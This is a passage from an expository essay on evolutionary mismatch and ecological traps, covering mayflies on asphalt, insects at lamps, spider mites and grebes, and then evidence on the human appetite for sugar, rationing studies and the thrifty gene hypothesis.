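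Animals may use degraded habitat without preferring it, as one reef fish in Papua New Guinea appears to do. Boström‐Einarsson, Bonin and colleagues (2025), in *Density dependent habitat selection in response to habitat loss*, surveyed 379 coral colonies during an outbreak of coral-eating starfish. Adult fish very rarely used dead colonies until about half the colonies around them were dead. On the worst-hit stretches, the surviving live colonies held more than twice the usual density of fish. In cages, young fish were more likely to choose a nearly empty colony when the other one was severely crowded. The adults were apparently avoiding crowds rather than mistaking dead coral for live coral. On the reef, however, young fish used dead coral more often where an adult was living on it. If they take an adult's presence as a sign of good coral, the adults' sensible choice could create a trap for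 the next generation. The study did not measure whether those young fish fared worse.

A preference for a polluted place doesn't by itself show that an animal has been misled. In *The influence of potential stressors on oviposition site selection*, Hale, Colombo and colleagues (2019) offered female midges water from four wetlands around Melbourne. The midges preferred to lay in water from the wetlands with more metal pollution, but their eggs and larvae survived there just as well. Females partly avoided salty water, but the eggs they did lay in it hatched less often and produced fewer adults.

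Many published claims fall short of this standard. Robertson warned in *A framework for understanding ecological traps and an evaluation of existing evidence* that much of the literature cited in support of ecological traps may be weak. Robertson and Blumstein later searched 594 papers and found 43 that demonstrated a trap and concerned species whose conservation status was known. About half of the species in those papers are threatened, though this may only mean that biologists pay more attention to rare animals.

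### Mayflies that lay eggs on roads

Mayflies grow up in water, and the adults have to find water to lay their eggs. They find it by the polarisation of light. Sunlight vibrates in every direction at right angles to its path, but light that glances off a smooth, level surface vibrates mostly horizontally. For most of the history of mayflies, a large surface that reflected horizontally polarised light was almost certainly water.

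Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics (1998), in *Why do mayflies lay their eggs en masse on dry asphalt roads?*, reported that roads attract swarming mayflies because asphalt reflects polarised light as water does. Horváth and Varjú (2004), in *Why Do Mayflies Lay Eggs on Dry Asphalt Roads?*, reject the explanations that mayflies lay eggs on roads because they use them as landmarks or because the roads are wet. Mayflies use landmarks when they swarm but never lay eggs on them, and they often lay on completely dry roads.

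A dark road may even give a stronger signal than a stream does. Let R be the intensity of the polarised reflection, and let b be the intensity, in each direction of vibration, of unpolarised light scattered back from below the surface. At the angle where the reflection is fully polarised, the degree of polarisation is:

d = R / (R + 2b)

If b is half of R over a shallow stream with a pale bed, d is 0.5. Black asphalt absorbs most of the light it does not reflect at its surface, so b might be only a tenth of R, which makes d about 0.83. These values are illustrative, but they show how a road could give an insect that relies on this cue a stronger sign of water than a stream does.

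The formula assumes a smooth surface, since a rough one scatters the reflection and weakens its polarisation. *Bioreplicated coatings for photovoltaic solar panels nearly eliminate light pollution* tested this in the field by counting mayfly landings on three surfaces over 49 periods of 14 minutes. Smooth black plastic attracted the most mayflies. A sheet textured like a rose petal attracted fewer when covered with glass and hardly any when uncovered. Some females laid eggs on the test surfaces. The experiment compared only artificial surfaces, so it supports the mechanism but does not show that mayflies prefer plastic to water.

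Lit bridges combine two misleading cues. Some mayflies fly upriver at night along the band of polarised moonlight on the water. *Lamp-Lit Bridges as Dual Light-Traps for the Night-Swarming Mayfly, Ephoron virgo* reports that unpolarised lamplight and polarised light each attract one such species. The lamps draw the insects to the bridge, and the asphalt below the lamps reflects polarised light. The females laid most of their eggs directly under the lamps, where the polarised reflection was generally strongest. Eggs laid on the road die, and the river is only a few metres below, so the bridge is a trap whether the mayflies prefer the road or just can't tell it from the river.

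### Insects that circle lamps

An old explanation for why insects gather at lamps is that they mistake the lamps for the moon. Robertson, Campbell and colleagues (2017), in *The interface of ecological novelty and behavioral context*, still describe artificial lights as imitating the moon that insects navigate by. Because the moon is so far away, an insect that keeps it at a constant angle flies straight, but one that does the same with a nearby lamp flies in a curve.

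In *Why flying insects gather at artificial light*, Fabian, Sondhi and colleagues (2024) recorded insects' flights in three dimensions, using motion capture in the laboratory and paired video cameras in the field. The insects turned their backs to the light, so they flew at right angles to its direction rather than steering directly toward it.

At night the sky is usually brighter than the ground, so an insect that keeps its back toward the brightest region stays upright. A nearby lamp is brighter than the sky, so an insect passing beside it rolls until its back faces the lamp. The force from its wings points toward its back, so its path bends around the light. If the insect passes over the lamp, the same reflex turns it upside down and it falls.

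On this account, the insect mistakes the lamp for the sky but does not prefer the lamp to anything, so lamps do not meet the strict test for a trap even though they kill insects. The recordings show flight around a lamp, not how insects come to be near it, so attraction from a distance may still play a part at bridges. If the reflex is the cause, a shade that hides the lamp from insects flying beside or above it should help even if the lamp stays just as bright.

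### A trap that formed without a new environment

People created the misleading cues on roads and bridges, but a trap can also form because the animals change. Mortier and Bonte (2020), in *Trapped by habitat choice*, worked with spider mites from a stock that already lived on tomato plants. In each generation, they took 100 females from each of twelve populations, placed them where a tomato leaf met a cucumber leaf, and waited a day. They then bred only the mites found on tomato in four populations, only those found on cucumber in another four, and alternated between the two in the last four. All the selected mites went back to tomato plants to breed.

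After ten generations, the mites still tended to choose cucumber, and their choice had not measurably changed in any of the populations. At the start, females produced about as many daughters on cucumber as on tomato. By the end they produced more on tomato, so the mites now tended to choose the plant on which they produced fewer daughters.

Mortier and Bonte describe this as a trap that emerged from adaptation, but decay probably contributed. They suspect that small populations lost genetic variants by chance, which lowered performance generally, while life on tomato preserved the ability to live there. The stock population, which they had not selected for choice, also came to do relatively better on tomato. The finding that both plants were equally good at the start is less certain, because it rests on the offspring of only eight females.

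Breeders predict the response to selection with the equation R = h²S. Here R is the change in the population's average after one generation (not the reflection in the earlier formula), S is the difference between the selected parents and the average, and h² is the share of the variation that parents pass on. Mortier and Bonte made selection on the mites' choice of plant as strong as their set-up allowed, but R stayed close to zero. The most likely reason is that the mites had few heritable differences in plant preference, perhaps because selection or chance had removed them earlier.

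### When traps do the most damage

Hale, Treml and Swearer (2015), in *Evaluating the metapopulation consequences of ecological traps*, simulated 3,000 metapopulations (sets of local populations linked by migration) to study when traps matter most. Each metapopulation was spread over 3 to 50 patches of habitat. They turned some patches into traps by making them more attractive and reducing survival or fertility there, then compared each metapopulation with and without its traps. After they removed cases that would have declined anyway or had no effective trap, 2,688 remained.

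Traps almost always did harm, lowering the growth rate by a median of about 45 per cent. The damage was greatest when traps made up much of the habitat, were very attractive and greatly reduced fitness. A trap's attractiveness affected the growth rate but had little effect on how long the metapopulation was likely to last. Species with high survival and fertility were the most susceptible, perhaps because they had the most to lose. In rare cases, traps were beneficial.

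Animals in the model prefer places like their birthplace, but they can't learn from a bad choice or evolve better preferences, so the model estimates the harm from a disposition that stays the same. The model in *How the type of anthropogenic change alters the consequences of ecological traps* includes evolution, and rapid evolution saves many of its populations from extinction. In that model, traps are more dangerous when an existing habitat deteriorates than when people add a new one. One likely reason is that many animals already live in the old habitat when it deteriorates.

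### Learning from a mistake

To learn from a mistake, an animal has to perceive a cue, respond to it, experience the outcome and then change its behaviour. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* uses these steps to explain why animals that can learn often fail to escape evolutionary traps. A fatal mistake kills the animal before it can change its behaviour. Learning from a choice made only once in a lifetime doesn't help either, because the animal never faces that choice again. Mayflies have both problems. According to Science News' *Confused mayflies wreak havoc on a Pennsylvania bridge*, the adults live for only 24 to 48 hours, and the females die as they release their eggs. A female that lays her eggs on a road cannot find out that they have failed, and other mayflies do not learn from her death.

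An animal that survives a mistake may still not learn from it. Many frogs leave a pond after laying, so a female whose tadpoles die when the pond dries out doesn't see the result. An animal may also treat repeated failures as bad luck if the option's results used to vary widely but were good on average. The opposite error, avoiding something good, can be especially persistent, because an animal that refuses a safe new food gets no evidence that the food is safe.

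Red-necked grebes learn from a bad choice of nesting pond, but what they learn can be out of date by the next year. These water birds nest on Polish fish ponds, which farmers stock with either newly hatched or year-old fish. The newly hatched fish grow to a good size for feeding grebe chicks. The year-old fish feed the adults in spring but are too big for the chicks to swallow by the time they hatch. Kloskowski (2021), in *Win-stay/lose-switch, prospecting-based settlement strategy may not be adaptive*, followed 93 decisions by marked birds about where to nest the next year. Grebes left a bad pond in 33 of 40 cases and a good pond in only 12 of 53. In 25 of those 33 moves, they went to a pond that had been good the year before.

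But farmers often change the fish from year to year. If half the ponds are good and a pond keeps its quality with probability p, a grebe that picks one of last year's good ponds gets a good one with probability p, while a random choice succeeds half the time. This rule therefore helps only if p is above one half. In Kloskowski's study, the share of ponds that changed ranged from a fifth to all, depending on place and year, so the same rule could be very useful or wrong every time.

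People can sometimes train animals to avoid a fatal mistake by exposing them to a version they can survive. Northern quolls, small carnivorous marsupials, die when they eat large cane toads, a poisonous species that people introduced to Australia. In a 2010 study, Stephanie O'Donnell, Jonathan Webb and Richard Shine fed captive quolls small dead toads containing a drug that causes nausea. After release, the trained quolls survived longer than untrained ones.

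The training uses a disposition quolls already have. Animals readily learn to avoid a food that has made them sick, because this learning protected their ancestors from poison. It also helps that quolls generalise from small toads to large ones. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* notes that a northern quoll that has had a bad experience with a small toad will also avoid a large one, which could kill it.

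### Inherited differences and refuges

Selection can correct a disposition without any individual learning, provided that the population has the heritable differences that the mites apparently lacked. Florian Altermatt and Dieter Ebert published evidence of this in small ermine moths in 2016. They collected young caterpillars from dark places and from places with decades of artificial lighting, raised them under the same conditions and tested the adults with a lamp. Moths from the lit places flew to the light less often. Because all the moths were raised alike, those from lit places probably hadn't just got used to street lamps. They probably inherited the difference, although their mothers' surroundings could have affected them in other ways.

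Selection may still be too slow. Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman point out that a population can die out if it falls below a critical size before it adapts. If a population of 10,000 animals halves each generation, 78 are left after seven generations. Under the strong selection in the earlier example of a shifted optimum, the trait moves only about half the way to the new optimum in that time. Losses should ease as the trait improves, but a population that small can die out by chance alone.

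A refuge, where the old disposition still works or the misleading cue is absent, can keep a population going for longer. It may also help the population escape the trap if animals prefer the kind of place where they grew up. Mortier and Bonte found that mites raised on tomato ended up on tomato more often than mites raised on cucumber. They reason that a trap based on such a preference should fade, because the few individuals that reach the better habitat despite their preference leave more offspring, which then tend to choose that habitat themselves. But a refuge gives little protection if a strongly attractive trap draws animals out of it. Robertson and Blumstein warn that numbers can then fall in good habitat too, which hides where the deaths occur.

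### Help from people

Conservationists usually change the misleading cue rather than the animal's disposition to respond to it. In Florida, they have replaced lamps near beaches with ones that emit longer wavelengths, which turtles don't see, and have shaded others to keep the light low. Robertson and Blumstein report that more than 80 coastal municipalities adopted lighting recommendations and that counts of green turtle nests rose a hundredfold, though other conservation measures contributed to that increase. A grid of white lines on solar panels almost eliminates their attraction for several groups of aquatic insects. Lamps near the base of bridges keep mayflies close to the water, where they can lay their eggs successfully.

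People can instead restore the outcome that the cue used to indicate, which makes the animals' preference useful again without changing the animals. Young African penguins travel to cold, plankton-rich water that once held plenty of sardines and anchovies, but fishing has removed most of those fish. Limited closures of fishing grounds improved chick survival and raised the population's growth rate by up to 1 per cent a year.

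These remedies last only as long as people maintain them. Turtles that hatch beside shaded lamps would still crawl toward unshaded ones. People also have to notice the problem and identify the cue, which is difficult when they can't perceive it themselves, as with polarised light. Sometimes the misleading cue disappears by luck. Robertson and Blumstein say the Australian jewel beetles stopped courting beer bottles after the manufacturer removed the bumps from the glass.

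### Conditions for recovery

A disposition can recover through learning, selection or outside correction. This applies to any disposition, because none of the three requires an animal or genes.

- **Learning:** The individual must survive its mistake, perceive the harm and connect it with what it did. It must face a similar choice again while the lesson is still true, and it must have tried, or be willing to try, something else.
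- **Selection:** Individuals must differ in the disposition and pass on those differences. The ones that make fewer mistakes must leave more successors, and enough of the population must last until the better version spreads.
- **Outside correction:** Someone else must notice the mistake and find its cause. That person must be able to change the cue, its consequences or the disposition itself, and must keep up the remedy if the disposition stays the same.

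Any one of these is enough to correct the disposition if all its conditions hold. Animals have more time if they have a refuge, or if the misleading cue is rare or does little harm, but this does not correct the disposition. If none of the three can work, the harm continues for as long as the cue does, and it is greatest where the cue is common, attractive and damaging to follow. Learning and selection will not correct a disposition that harms only others and has no consequences for the individual or its successors, so it can only be corrected from outside.

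## The human appetite for sugar

The liking for sweet food is the most familiar human example of evolutionary mismatch, and writers on AI often cite it. Yong and colleagues express it as a rule to eat food at once if it tastes sweet. The rule suited people who were often short of food, because sweetness indicated a rich source of energy, such as ripe fruit, and food left for later might be gone. Sugar is now cheap and always available, so people who follow the rule can damage their health.

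A sweet taste indicates energy, and a sugary drink contains energy, so the taste is accurate. But a well-fed person gains little from more energy, so enjoying the drink is a misresponse. A diet drink produces a misrepresentation, because its taste indicates energy that isn't there.

The familiar story about sugar combines three claims: people are born liking sweetness, natural selection preserved the liking because sweet food was useful, and sugar, rather than something else in the modern diet, causes the harm. The evidence is better for the first two than for the third.

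### From taste to preference

Sweet taste begins at a receptor made of two proteins, T1R2 and T1R3, on cells in the taste buds. When sugar binds to the receptor, the cell signals a nerve, and the brain produces a sensation of sweetness and a feeling of pleasure. According to *The Regulation of Energy Intake in Infancy*, sucrose (table sugar) can make an infant's body release its own opioids. The effect is strong enough that medical staff use a 24 per cent sucrose solution to reduce newborns' pain during procedures such as immunisations.

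Newborns respond to sweetness before they have had much chance to learn what it predicts. They make different faces for sweet, sour and bitter liquids, and *The Influence of Taste Liking* reports that their sucking and, to some extent, the amount they swallow follow the same pattern. But up to the age of six months, infants make only 3 to 5 per cent more expressions of liking for sucrose than for water.

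Breast milk is naturally sweet, so the liking for sweetness may have spread because it encouraged babies to feed. Helping people find ripe fruit is a separate possible reason, and both could have contributed. If milk was the main reason, the liking still serves its original function in every baby who breastfeeds, and it causes trouble only when it persists into later life.

A second signal comes from the gut. Mice that cannot taste sweetness still learn to prefer sugar water to plain water. In 2020, Hwei-Ee Tan, Charles Zuker and colleagues traced this preference to a pathway that detects sugar in the intestine and signals the brain through the vagus nerve. The artificial sweetener they tested did not activate it. Such a signal lets an animal learn which flavours bring energy. *Review of the nutritional benefits and risks related to intense sweeteners* describes experiments in which children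 also came to prefer flavours that accompanied calories, a preference that sweetness alone could not explain.

Experience also teaches children which foods should be sweet. *Determinants of Sweetness Preference* describes a study of two-year-olds, some of whom had drunk sweetened water as babies. Those children drank more sweetened water than the others, but no more Kool-Aid, a sweet fruit-flavoured drink. Children who already knew Kool-Aid drank more of it than those who didn't. The children had apparently learned to like particular sweet drinks, not to want sweetness more in general.

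The inborn liking for sweetness is well established, but it is less certain whether early diet changes this general liking. *Sweetness preference and its impact on energy intake and body weight* reports on a systematic review in which seven of ten intervention studies found that early exposure to sweet tastes had no effect on later intake. *Associations between Infant Dietary Intakes and Liking for Sweetness and Fattiness Sensations* found almost no relation between how much sugar children ate as infants and how much they liked sweetness at ages 8 to 12. But British adults who spent the longest part of early life under sugar rationing reported a weaker preference for sweet foods, according to *Dietary sugar exposure in early life*.

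### Animals that lost the taste

If selection preserved the taste for sugar because sweet food was useful, animals that stopped eating sweet food should tend to lose that taste, as cats did. *Cats and Carbohydrates* reports that cats cannot tell sugar water from plain water, and that a facial nerve that responds to salty, sour and bitter tastes does not respond to sugar. Li, Li and colleagues (2005), in *Pseudogenization of a Sweet-Receptor Gene Accounts for Cats' Indifference toward Sugar*, traced the indifference to a broken gene. Cats still make T1R3, one half of the sweet receptor, but *Tas1r2*, the gene for the other half, no longer works in cats or lions.

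*A Matter of Taste* reports that several lineages of meat-eaters lost *Tas1r2* independently, which is harder to explain as an accident than a single loss would be. But the Canadian otter and the ferret also eat meat and still have an intact gene. They may use it for something else, or they may not have lost it yet, since a useless gene can survive for a long time before a damaging mutation happens to spread.

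Birds lost *Tas1r2* early in their history, but hummingbirds live mainly on nectar. *Functional Analyses of Bitter Taste Receptors in Domestic Cats (Felis catus)* reports that they now detect sugar with a receptor that originally responded to amino acids, the building blocks of protein.

Together these cases are good evidence that the ability to taste sugar changes with diet over evolutionary time. They are much weaker evidence of how strong the human appetite for sugar should be, because a species with a working receptor could have either a mild liking or a craving.

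### What changed

In *Sweetness and Power*, the anthropologist Sidney Mintz estimated that the English consumed about four pounds of sugar per person a year in 1700 and eighteen in 1800. Plantations worked by enslaved people, and later beet sugar and cheap transport, turned a luxury into an ordinary food. Ultra-processed foods, which are industrial products made largely from cheap extracted ingredients and additives, now supply about 90 per cent of the energy Americans get from added sugars, according to *Advances in Nutrition Science and Integrative Physiology*.

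The form of sugar changed too. A can of cola contains about as much sugar as two apples, but it has no fibre and needs no chewing, so people can easily consume a lot of sugar before they feel full.

Concentrated sugar is not new, however. Honey is about four fifths sugar and has almost no fibre. Frank Marlowe and colleagues estimated in 2014 that it supplies about 15 per cent of the calories of the Hadza, foragers in northern Tanzania. That alone exceeds the World Health Organization's recommended limit of 10 per cent for free sugars, which include honey, yet obesity is rare among the Hadza. Some foragers in central Africa get most of their calories from honey for part of the year.

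These diets make it hard to treat concentrated sweetness as a supernormal stimulus that human ancestors never met. But foragers don't have a constant supply that takes almost no effort to get. A Hadza man has to find a nest, climb to it, smoke out the bees and put up with stings, and honey is plentiful only in some seasons. A rule to eat all the honey one can find does little harm if the next nest is a day's work away.

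For their body size, the Hadza use about as much energy per day as people in industrial countries. This complicates another part of the usual story, that people become obese because they burn less energy than their ancestors did. In a 2012 study, Herman Pontzer and colleagues gave 30 Hadza adults water labelled with rare isotopes, whose rate of loss from the body shows how much energy a person uses. The Hadza walked far more than people in industrial countries, but their bodies apparently spent less energy on other processes.

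Amanda McGrosky, Pontzer and colleagues extended the comparison in 2025 to 4,213 adults in 34 populations. Energy use adjusted for body size was slightly lower in richer societies, but this explained only about a tenth of the difference in obesity. Physical activity still protects the heart, as Lea and colleagues argue. But the rise in obesity seems to be due mainly to what and how much people eat.

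### Feeding trials and the part played by sugar

Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues (2019), in *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain*, kept 20 adults in a hospital research ward for four weeks. Each person ate an ultra-processed diet for two weeks and an unprocessed one for two weeks, in random order. The meals offered had similar amounts of calories, sugar, fat, fibre and salt, and people could eat as much as they liked. They ate 508 more kilocalories a day on the ultra-processed diet, gaining 0.9 kilograms, and lost the same amount on the unprocessed one.

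People in this trial ate about 93 grams of sugar a day on the ultra-processed diet and 97 grams on the unprocessed one. A greater quantity of sugar therefore did not cause the overeating, though popular accounts treat the trial as evidence against sugar. The ultra-processed diet led people to eat about 70 grams more carbohydrate a day, which must have been mostly starch. About half the sugar in the ultra-processed meals was added, compared with 1 per cent in the unprocessed ones, so the trial cannot rule out an effect of sugar's form.

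People rated the two diets about equally pleasant, so greater pleasure does not seem to explain the difference in intake either. They ate the ultra-processed meals faster, and the food in those meals, excluding drinks, contained about 85 per cent more energy per gram. It also contained slightly less protein. If people eat until they have had enough protein, they will eat more when their food contains less of it, and Hall and colleagues calculate that this could explain at most about half the difference.

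A later analysis of the same trial, *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake*, found that people on the unprocessed diet tended to choose fruit, vegetables and other bulky foods. Their meals weighed 57 per cent more but contained about 110 fewer kilocalories. Human appetite can evidently limit intake when the available foods are bulky enough.

In *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets*, Forde, Heuven and colleagues (2025) gave 41 adults two diets for two weeks each, both made up almost entirely of ultra-processed food. Participants ate 369 fewer kilocalories a day on the diet whose textures made them eat slowly, although they liked the meals on both diets about equally. Texture can therefore change intake substantially even when the degree of processing stays the same.

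Longer trials have found smaller effects on weight. *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines* (Dicken, Jassil and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which 55 overweight adults in England were given a minimally processed diet and an ultra-processed diet for eight weeks each, both based on official advice. They lost about 2 per cent of their body weight on the minimally processed diet and 1 per cent on the ultra-processed one. Their cravings for savoury food also fell more on the minimally processed diet. The difference for sweet food was similar, but small enough to be due to chance.

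In a trial published in 2012, Janne de Ruyter, Martijn Katan and colleagues isolated the effect of sugar by giving 641 children in the Netherlands a daily 250-millilitre drink that contained either sugar or artificial sweetener. Neither the children nor the researchers handing out the drinks knew which kind each child received. Over 18 months, the children given the sugar-free drink gained about one kilogram less. *Review of the nutritional benefits and risks related to intense sweeteners* notes that both drinks left the children equally satisfied, which would explain why those given sugar did not cut back enough on other food to offset the extra calories.

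### Children born around the end of sugar rationing

Britain rationed sugar from the Second World War until September 1953. Average adult consumption rose from 41 grams a day in early 1953 to about 80 grams in the third quarter of 1954. *Exposure to sugar rationing in the first 1000 days of life* (Gracner, Boone and Gertler, 2024) uses records from UK Biobank, a large health study, to compare people conceived just before rationing ended with people conceived just after. The physician Peter Attia gives the sample as 60,183.

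Rationing in early life reduced the risk of type 2 diabetes by about 35 per cent and delayed its onset by about four years. It reduced the risk of high blood pressure by about 20 per cent and delayed its onset by about two years. Rationing during pregnancy alone accounted for about a third of the reduction in risk. The protection was greater if rationing continued after birth, especially beyond six months, when babies start to eat solid food. This pattern suggests that the children's own diet had a direct effect, as well as their mothers' diet.

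Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to heart disease in 63,433 people in *Exposure to sugar rationing in first 1000 days after conception*. Those who lived under rationing in the womb and for one to two years after birth had a 20 per cent lower rate of cardiovascular disease than those who never did. Both studies use the same database and historical event, so the second is less independent than a study from another country would be.

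Parents did not choose when rationing ended, so the comparison avoids a common problem in nutrition research, where people who eat little sugar tend to be healthier in other ways. But nobody recorded what each mother or baby ate. Other foods also came off the ration over the following year, although the economist Emily Oster notes that their consumption changed little. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre cautions that lifestyles and obesity rates were different in the 1950s, so the effect may not be the same size in children today.

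With those limits, the studies are strong evidence that early exposure to sugar itself can do lasting harm. They do not measure how much the sugar people eat as adults harms them.

### Thrifty genes and drifting genes

In 1962, the geneticist James Neel tried to explain why diabetes is common even though it is harmful and partly genetic. He proposed that the genes behind it were "thrifty", meaning that they helped people store energy when food was plentiful and survive when it was scarce, and became harmful only when food was always plentiful. Later writers applied the idea to obesity.

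The biologist John Speakman rejects this explanation. He argues that severe famines were rare and killed mainly small children and old people, whose deaths would do little to favour fatter adults. If famine had selected for fatness throughout human evolution, he adds, nearly everyone would now carry the thrifty genes and grow fat when food is plentiful, but many people stay thin.

A simple model shows how much the second argument depends on time. Let p be the frequency of a thrifty variant, and suppose each copy multiplies a carrier's expected number of offspring by 1 + s. After one generation, the new frequency p′ satisfies:

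p′ / (1 − p′) = (1 + s) × p / (1 − p)

A thrifty gene variant with a 1 per cent selective advantage takes about 920 generations, or nearly 28,000 years, to rise from 1 to 99 per cent of the gene pool. If famines had selected for it over hundreds of thousands of years, almost everyone would now carry it. But if serious famines began with farming about 12,000 years ago, the variant has had only about 400 generations to spread and would have reached 35 per cent. Many people are thin, which is evidence against an ancient thrifty gene but not against a recent one.

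The dispute over a recent thrifty gene is about whether the selection coefficient, s, could be that large. Andrew Prentice and colleagues replied to Speakman in 2008 that famine also reduces fertility, so fatter women could have had an advantage even if few young adults died. But most variants linked to obesity add very little weight, so the advantage of any one of them would be small.

Speakman proposes instead that the genes drifted. He suggests that predators once kept human ancestors from becoming fat, because a heavy animal is easier to catch. After weapons, fire and life in groups reduced this danger about two million years ago, mutations that allowed more fat did little harm, and some became common by chance. This would explain why people differ so much in their tendency to gain weight.

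In 2016, Guanlin Wang and Speakman tested 115 genetic variants associated with body mass index for signs of positive selection. Nine showed such signs, and in five of those, selection had favoured the variant for leanness. At the threshold they used, chance alone would produce about six positive results. These findings are poor support for the thrifty gene hypothesis, though they are not direct evidence for Speakman's account of predators. *The Evolutionary Misfit* (Amatori, 2025) lists similar criticisms of Neel, including that he neglected the many genes that affect metabolism.

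The best candidate for a thrifty variant is in the gene *CREBRF*. In a 2016 study of more than 5,000 Samoans, Ryan Minster and colleagues reported that each copy of the variant raises body mass index by about 1.4 points. About a quarter of the copies of the gene in Samoa carry the variant, which is almost absent outside the Pacific. In laboratory cells it increased fat storage and reduced energy use. Lea and colleagues say the variant shows signs of past selection.

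However, small groups of voyagers settled the Pacific islands, and a variant can become common by chance when a few people start a population. The variant also only partly fits Neel's hypothesis, because carriers are heavier but have a lower risk of diabetes, the disease he set out to explain. Even if selection did favour the *CREBRF* variant, one variant in one region cannot explain obesity worldwide.

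If genes for fatness spread by genetic drift, whether the result counts as mismatch again depends on the definition. Cofnas would not call it mismatch, because the genes never had a selected effect to lose, but Lloyd and colleagues would, provided that the genes now do harm.

The case for the sweet tooth as an evolutionary mismatch does not depend on Neel's thrifty gene hypothesis, which is about how bodies store energy and why some people store more than others. Almost everyone likes sweetness from birth, and the evidence that selection preserved this liking comes from comparisons between species. The effects of sugary drinks and early rationing do not depend on a history of famine either.

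### The three tests applied to sugar

Type 2 diabetes and obesity meet the first of the three tests for mismatch, since both are rare among people who live by foraging or small-scale farming and common in industrial societies. The effects of the appetite for sugar could have become worse even if the appetite stayed the same.

The second test requires identifying a difference between the environments. The rationing study shows that sugar meets this test for diabetes, and the Dutch trial shows that it does for weight gain in children. But both identify sugar as one cause among several. The trials of ultra-processed food show that texture and energy density can also drive overeating, and the Hadza show that people can eat plenty of honey without getting fat if the rest of their way of life is very different.

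The physiological evidence for a mechanism is good, but the genetic evidence is incomplete. Sugary drinks add energy without making people feel proportionately fuller. *Early-Life Sugar Restrictions Reduce Genetic Disparities in Adult Adiposity*, by Gracner, Boone and colleagues, adds evidence that genes and sugar interact. Among people who grew up without rationing, obesity was three times as common in those with high genetic risk as in those with low risk. Sugar restriction up to the age of two narrowed that gap by 40 per cent. The effect of the genes depended on the environment, as a mismatch predicts, but the result does not show that the same genes were once useful.

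The sweet tooth is a well-supported case of an old disposition in a new environment. Sugar is a proven but partial cause of the resulting disease, and the evidence does not support using the sweet tooth to explain obesity as a whole.

### Restraining, satisfying or replacing the appetite

People rarely learn to avoid sugar by experiencing its effects, because the pleasure is immediate and the disease takes decades to develop. They can learn about the harm from others, but they still like sugar once they know. According to *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Sweet Taste Liking and Related Traits*, 9 per cent of children and 19 per cent of adults in the United Kingdom keep to the recommended limit on sugar. Some of the rest may not know the limit, so these figures are an inexact measure of how weak a remedy knowledge is.

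Rationing restrained sugar consumption for more than a decade, and consumption almost doubled within about a year after rationing ended. People's appetite for sugar had persisted while rationing kept them from acting on it.

Taxes are a milder restraint. Scott Kaplan and colleagues reported in 2024 that taxes on sugary drinks in five American cities raised prices by 33 per cent and reduced purchases by the same amount. Britain based its 2018 levy on how much sugar a drink contains, so that manufacturers could avoid it by changing their recipes. Peter Scarborough and colleagues found that the share of drinks above the taxable level fell from about half to 15 per cent, so shoppers could buy the same brands and get less sugar. Evidence that such taxes reduce disease is weaker, partly because disease takes so long to appear.

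Calorie-free sweeteners satisfy the taste for sugar without supplying its energy. They correct for an appetite poorly suited to modern diets by giving the body a false signal of calories, which is meant to be harmless. The European SWEET trial, published in 2025, followed 341 overweight adults for a year, starting with a two-month weight-loss diet. Those who then replaced sugary products with versions containing sweeteners kept off 1.6 kilograms more than those who cut down on sugar without using sweeteners.

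The World Health Organization advised in 2023 against using sweeteners to control weight. Its review found small benefits in short trials, but long-term observational studies linked sweeteners to diabetes and heart disease. People who are already gaining weight are more likely to choose diet drinks, which could produce that link even if sweeteners do no harm. If the gut pathway found in mice works the same way in humans, sweeteners would satisfy only part of the appetite for sugar.

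Drugs such as semaglutide imitate a hormone that the gut releases after a meal, and they reduce both general hunger and the desire for sweet food. In a trial of 1,961 adults that John Wilding and colleagues published in 2021, people who took semaglutide for 68 weeks lost 14.9 per cent of their weight, against 2.4 per cent with a placebo. A year after treatment stopped, those who had taken the drug had regained two thirds of what they had lost. The drug restrains appetite far more than advice or taxes do, but like them it leaves the old disposition in place.

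If the appetite were replaced, people would no longer want much sugar even when it was free and no drug or rule held them back. Cats already lack the appetite, but their ancestors lost it through mutation over many generations. Changing an adult's diet does not seem to have the same effect. In a trial published in 2025, Eva Čad and colleagues gave 180 adults diets with few, some or many sweet foods for six months, and the participants' liking for sweetness did not change. The weaker preference reported by people born under rationing suggests that the appetite may be easier to change in early childhood, but that evidence comes from adults describing their own tastes decades later.

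### Harm to health and loss of offspring

Sugar could shorten many lives and still have little effect on reproductive fitness, because diabetes and heart disease usually appear after people have had most of their children. It could even have raised fitness where cheap calories helped poor families survive.

*Effect of ultra-processed food consumption on male reproductive and metabolic health* (2025) describes a trial in which men ate both an ultra-processed and an unprocessed diet. According to Newser's *Ultraprocessed Food Shows a 'Big Shocker' for Men* (2025), 43 healthy men aged 20 to 35 spent three weeks on each diet. The University of Copenhagen (2025) reports that two hormones needed for sperm production fell on the ultra-processed diet. The men also had more of a hormone-disrupting chemical from plastics, so packaging or processing may have been responsible for the drop, rather than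 the food's ingredients.

Huang (2026), in *Ultra-processed food intake and male reproductive function*, reviews studies that link diets high in ultra-processed food to lower sperm counts and a lower chance of conception. Huang considers the evidence limited, because men who eat a lot of ultra-processed food also differ from other men in their general diet and habits. None of this research isolates sugar, and a temporary fall in a hormone need not change how many children a man has. To show that sugar reduces fitness, researchers would have to count the children, and preferably the grandchildren, of otherwise similar people who ate different amounts of it.

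The appetite for sugar can count as a mismatch even though nobody has shown that it lowers fitness. Lloyd and colleagues include harm to welfare in their definition, and for Cofnas it is enough that the liking no longer relieves a shortage of energy. An evolutionary trap, however, must lower fitness, so the appetite has not been shown to be one. If it doesn't reduce the number of descendants, selection will not weaken it, however much disease it causes, and people will have to correct it themselves.

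## Falling birth rates amid abundance

Birth rates show more directly than sugar-related disease whether human dispositions still serve reproduction. Demographers usually measure them by the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if she lived through her fertile years and gave birth at the current rate for each age. Without migration, a population needs a rate of about 2.1 to keep its size, rather than exactly two, mainly because some children die before they can become parents.

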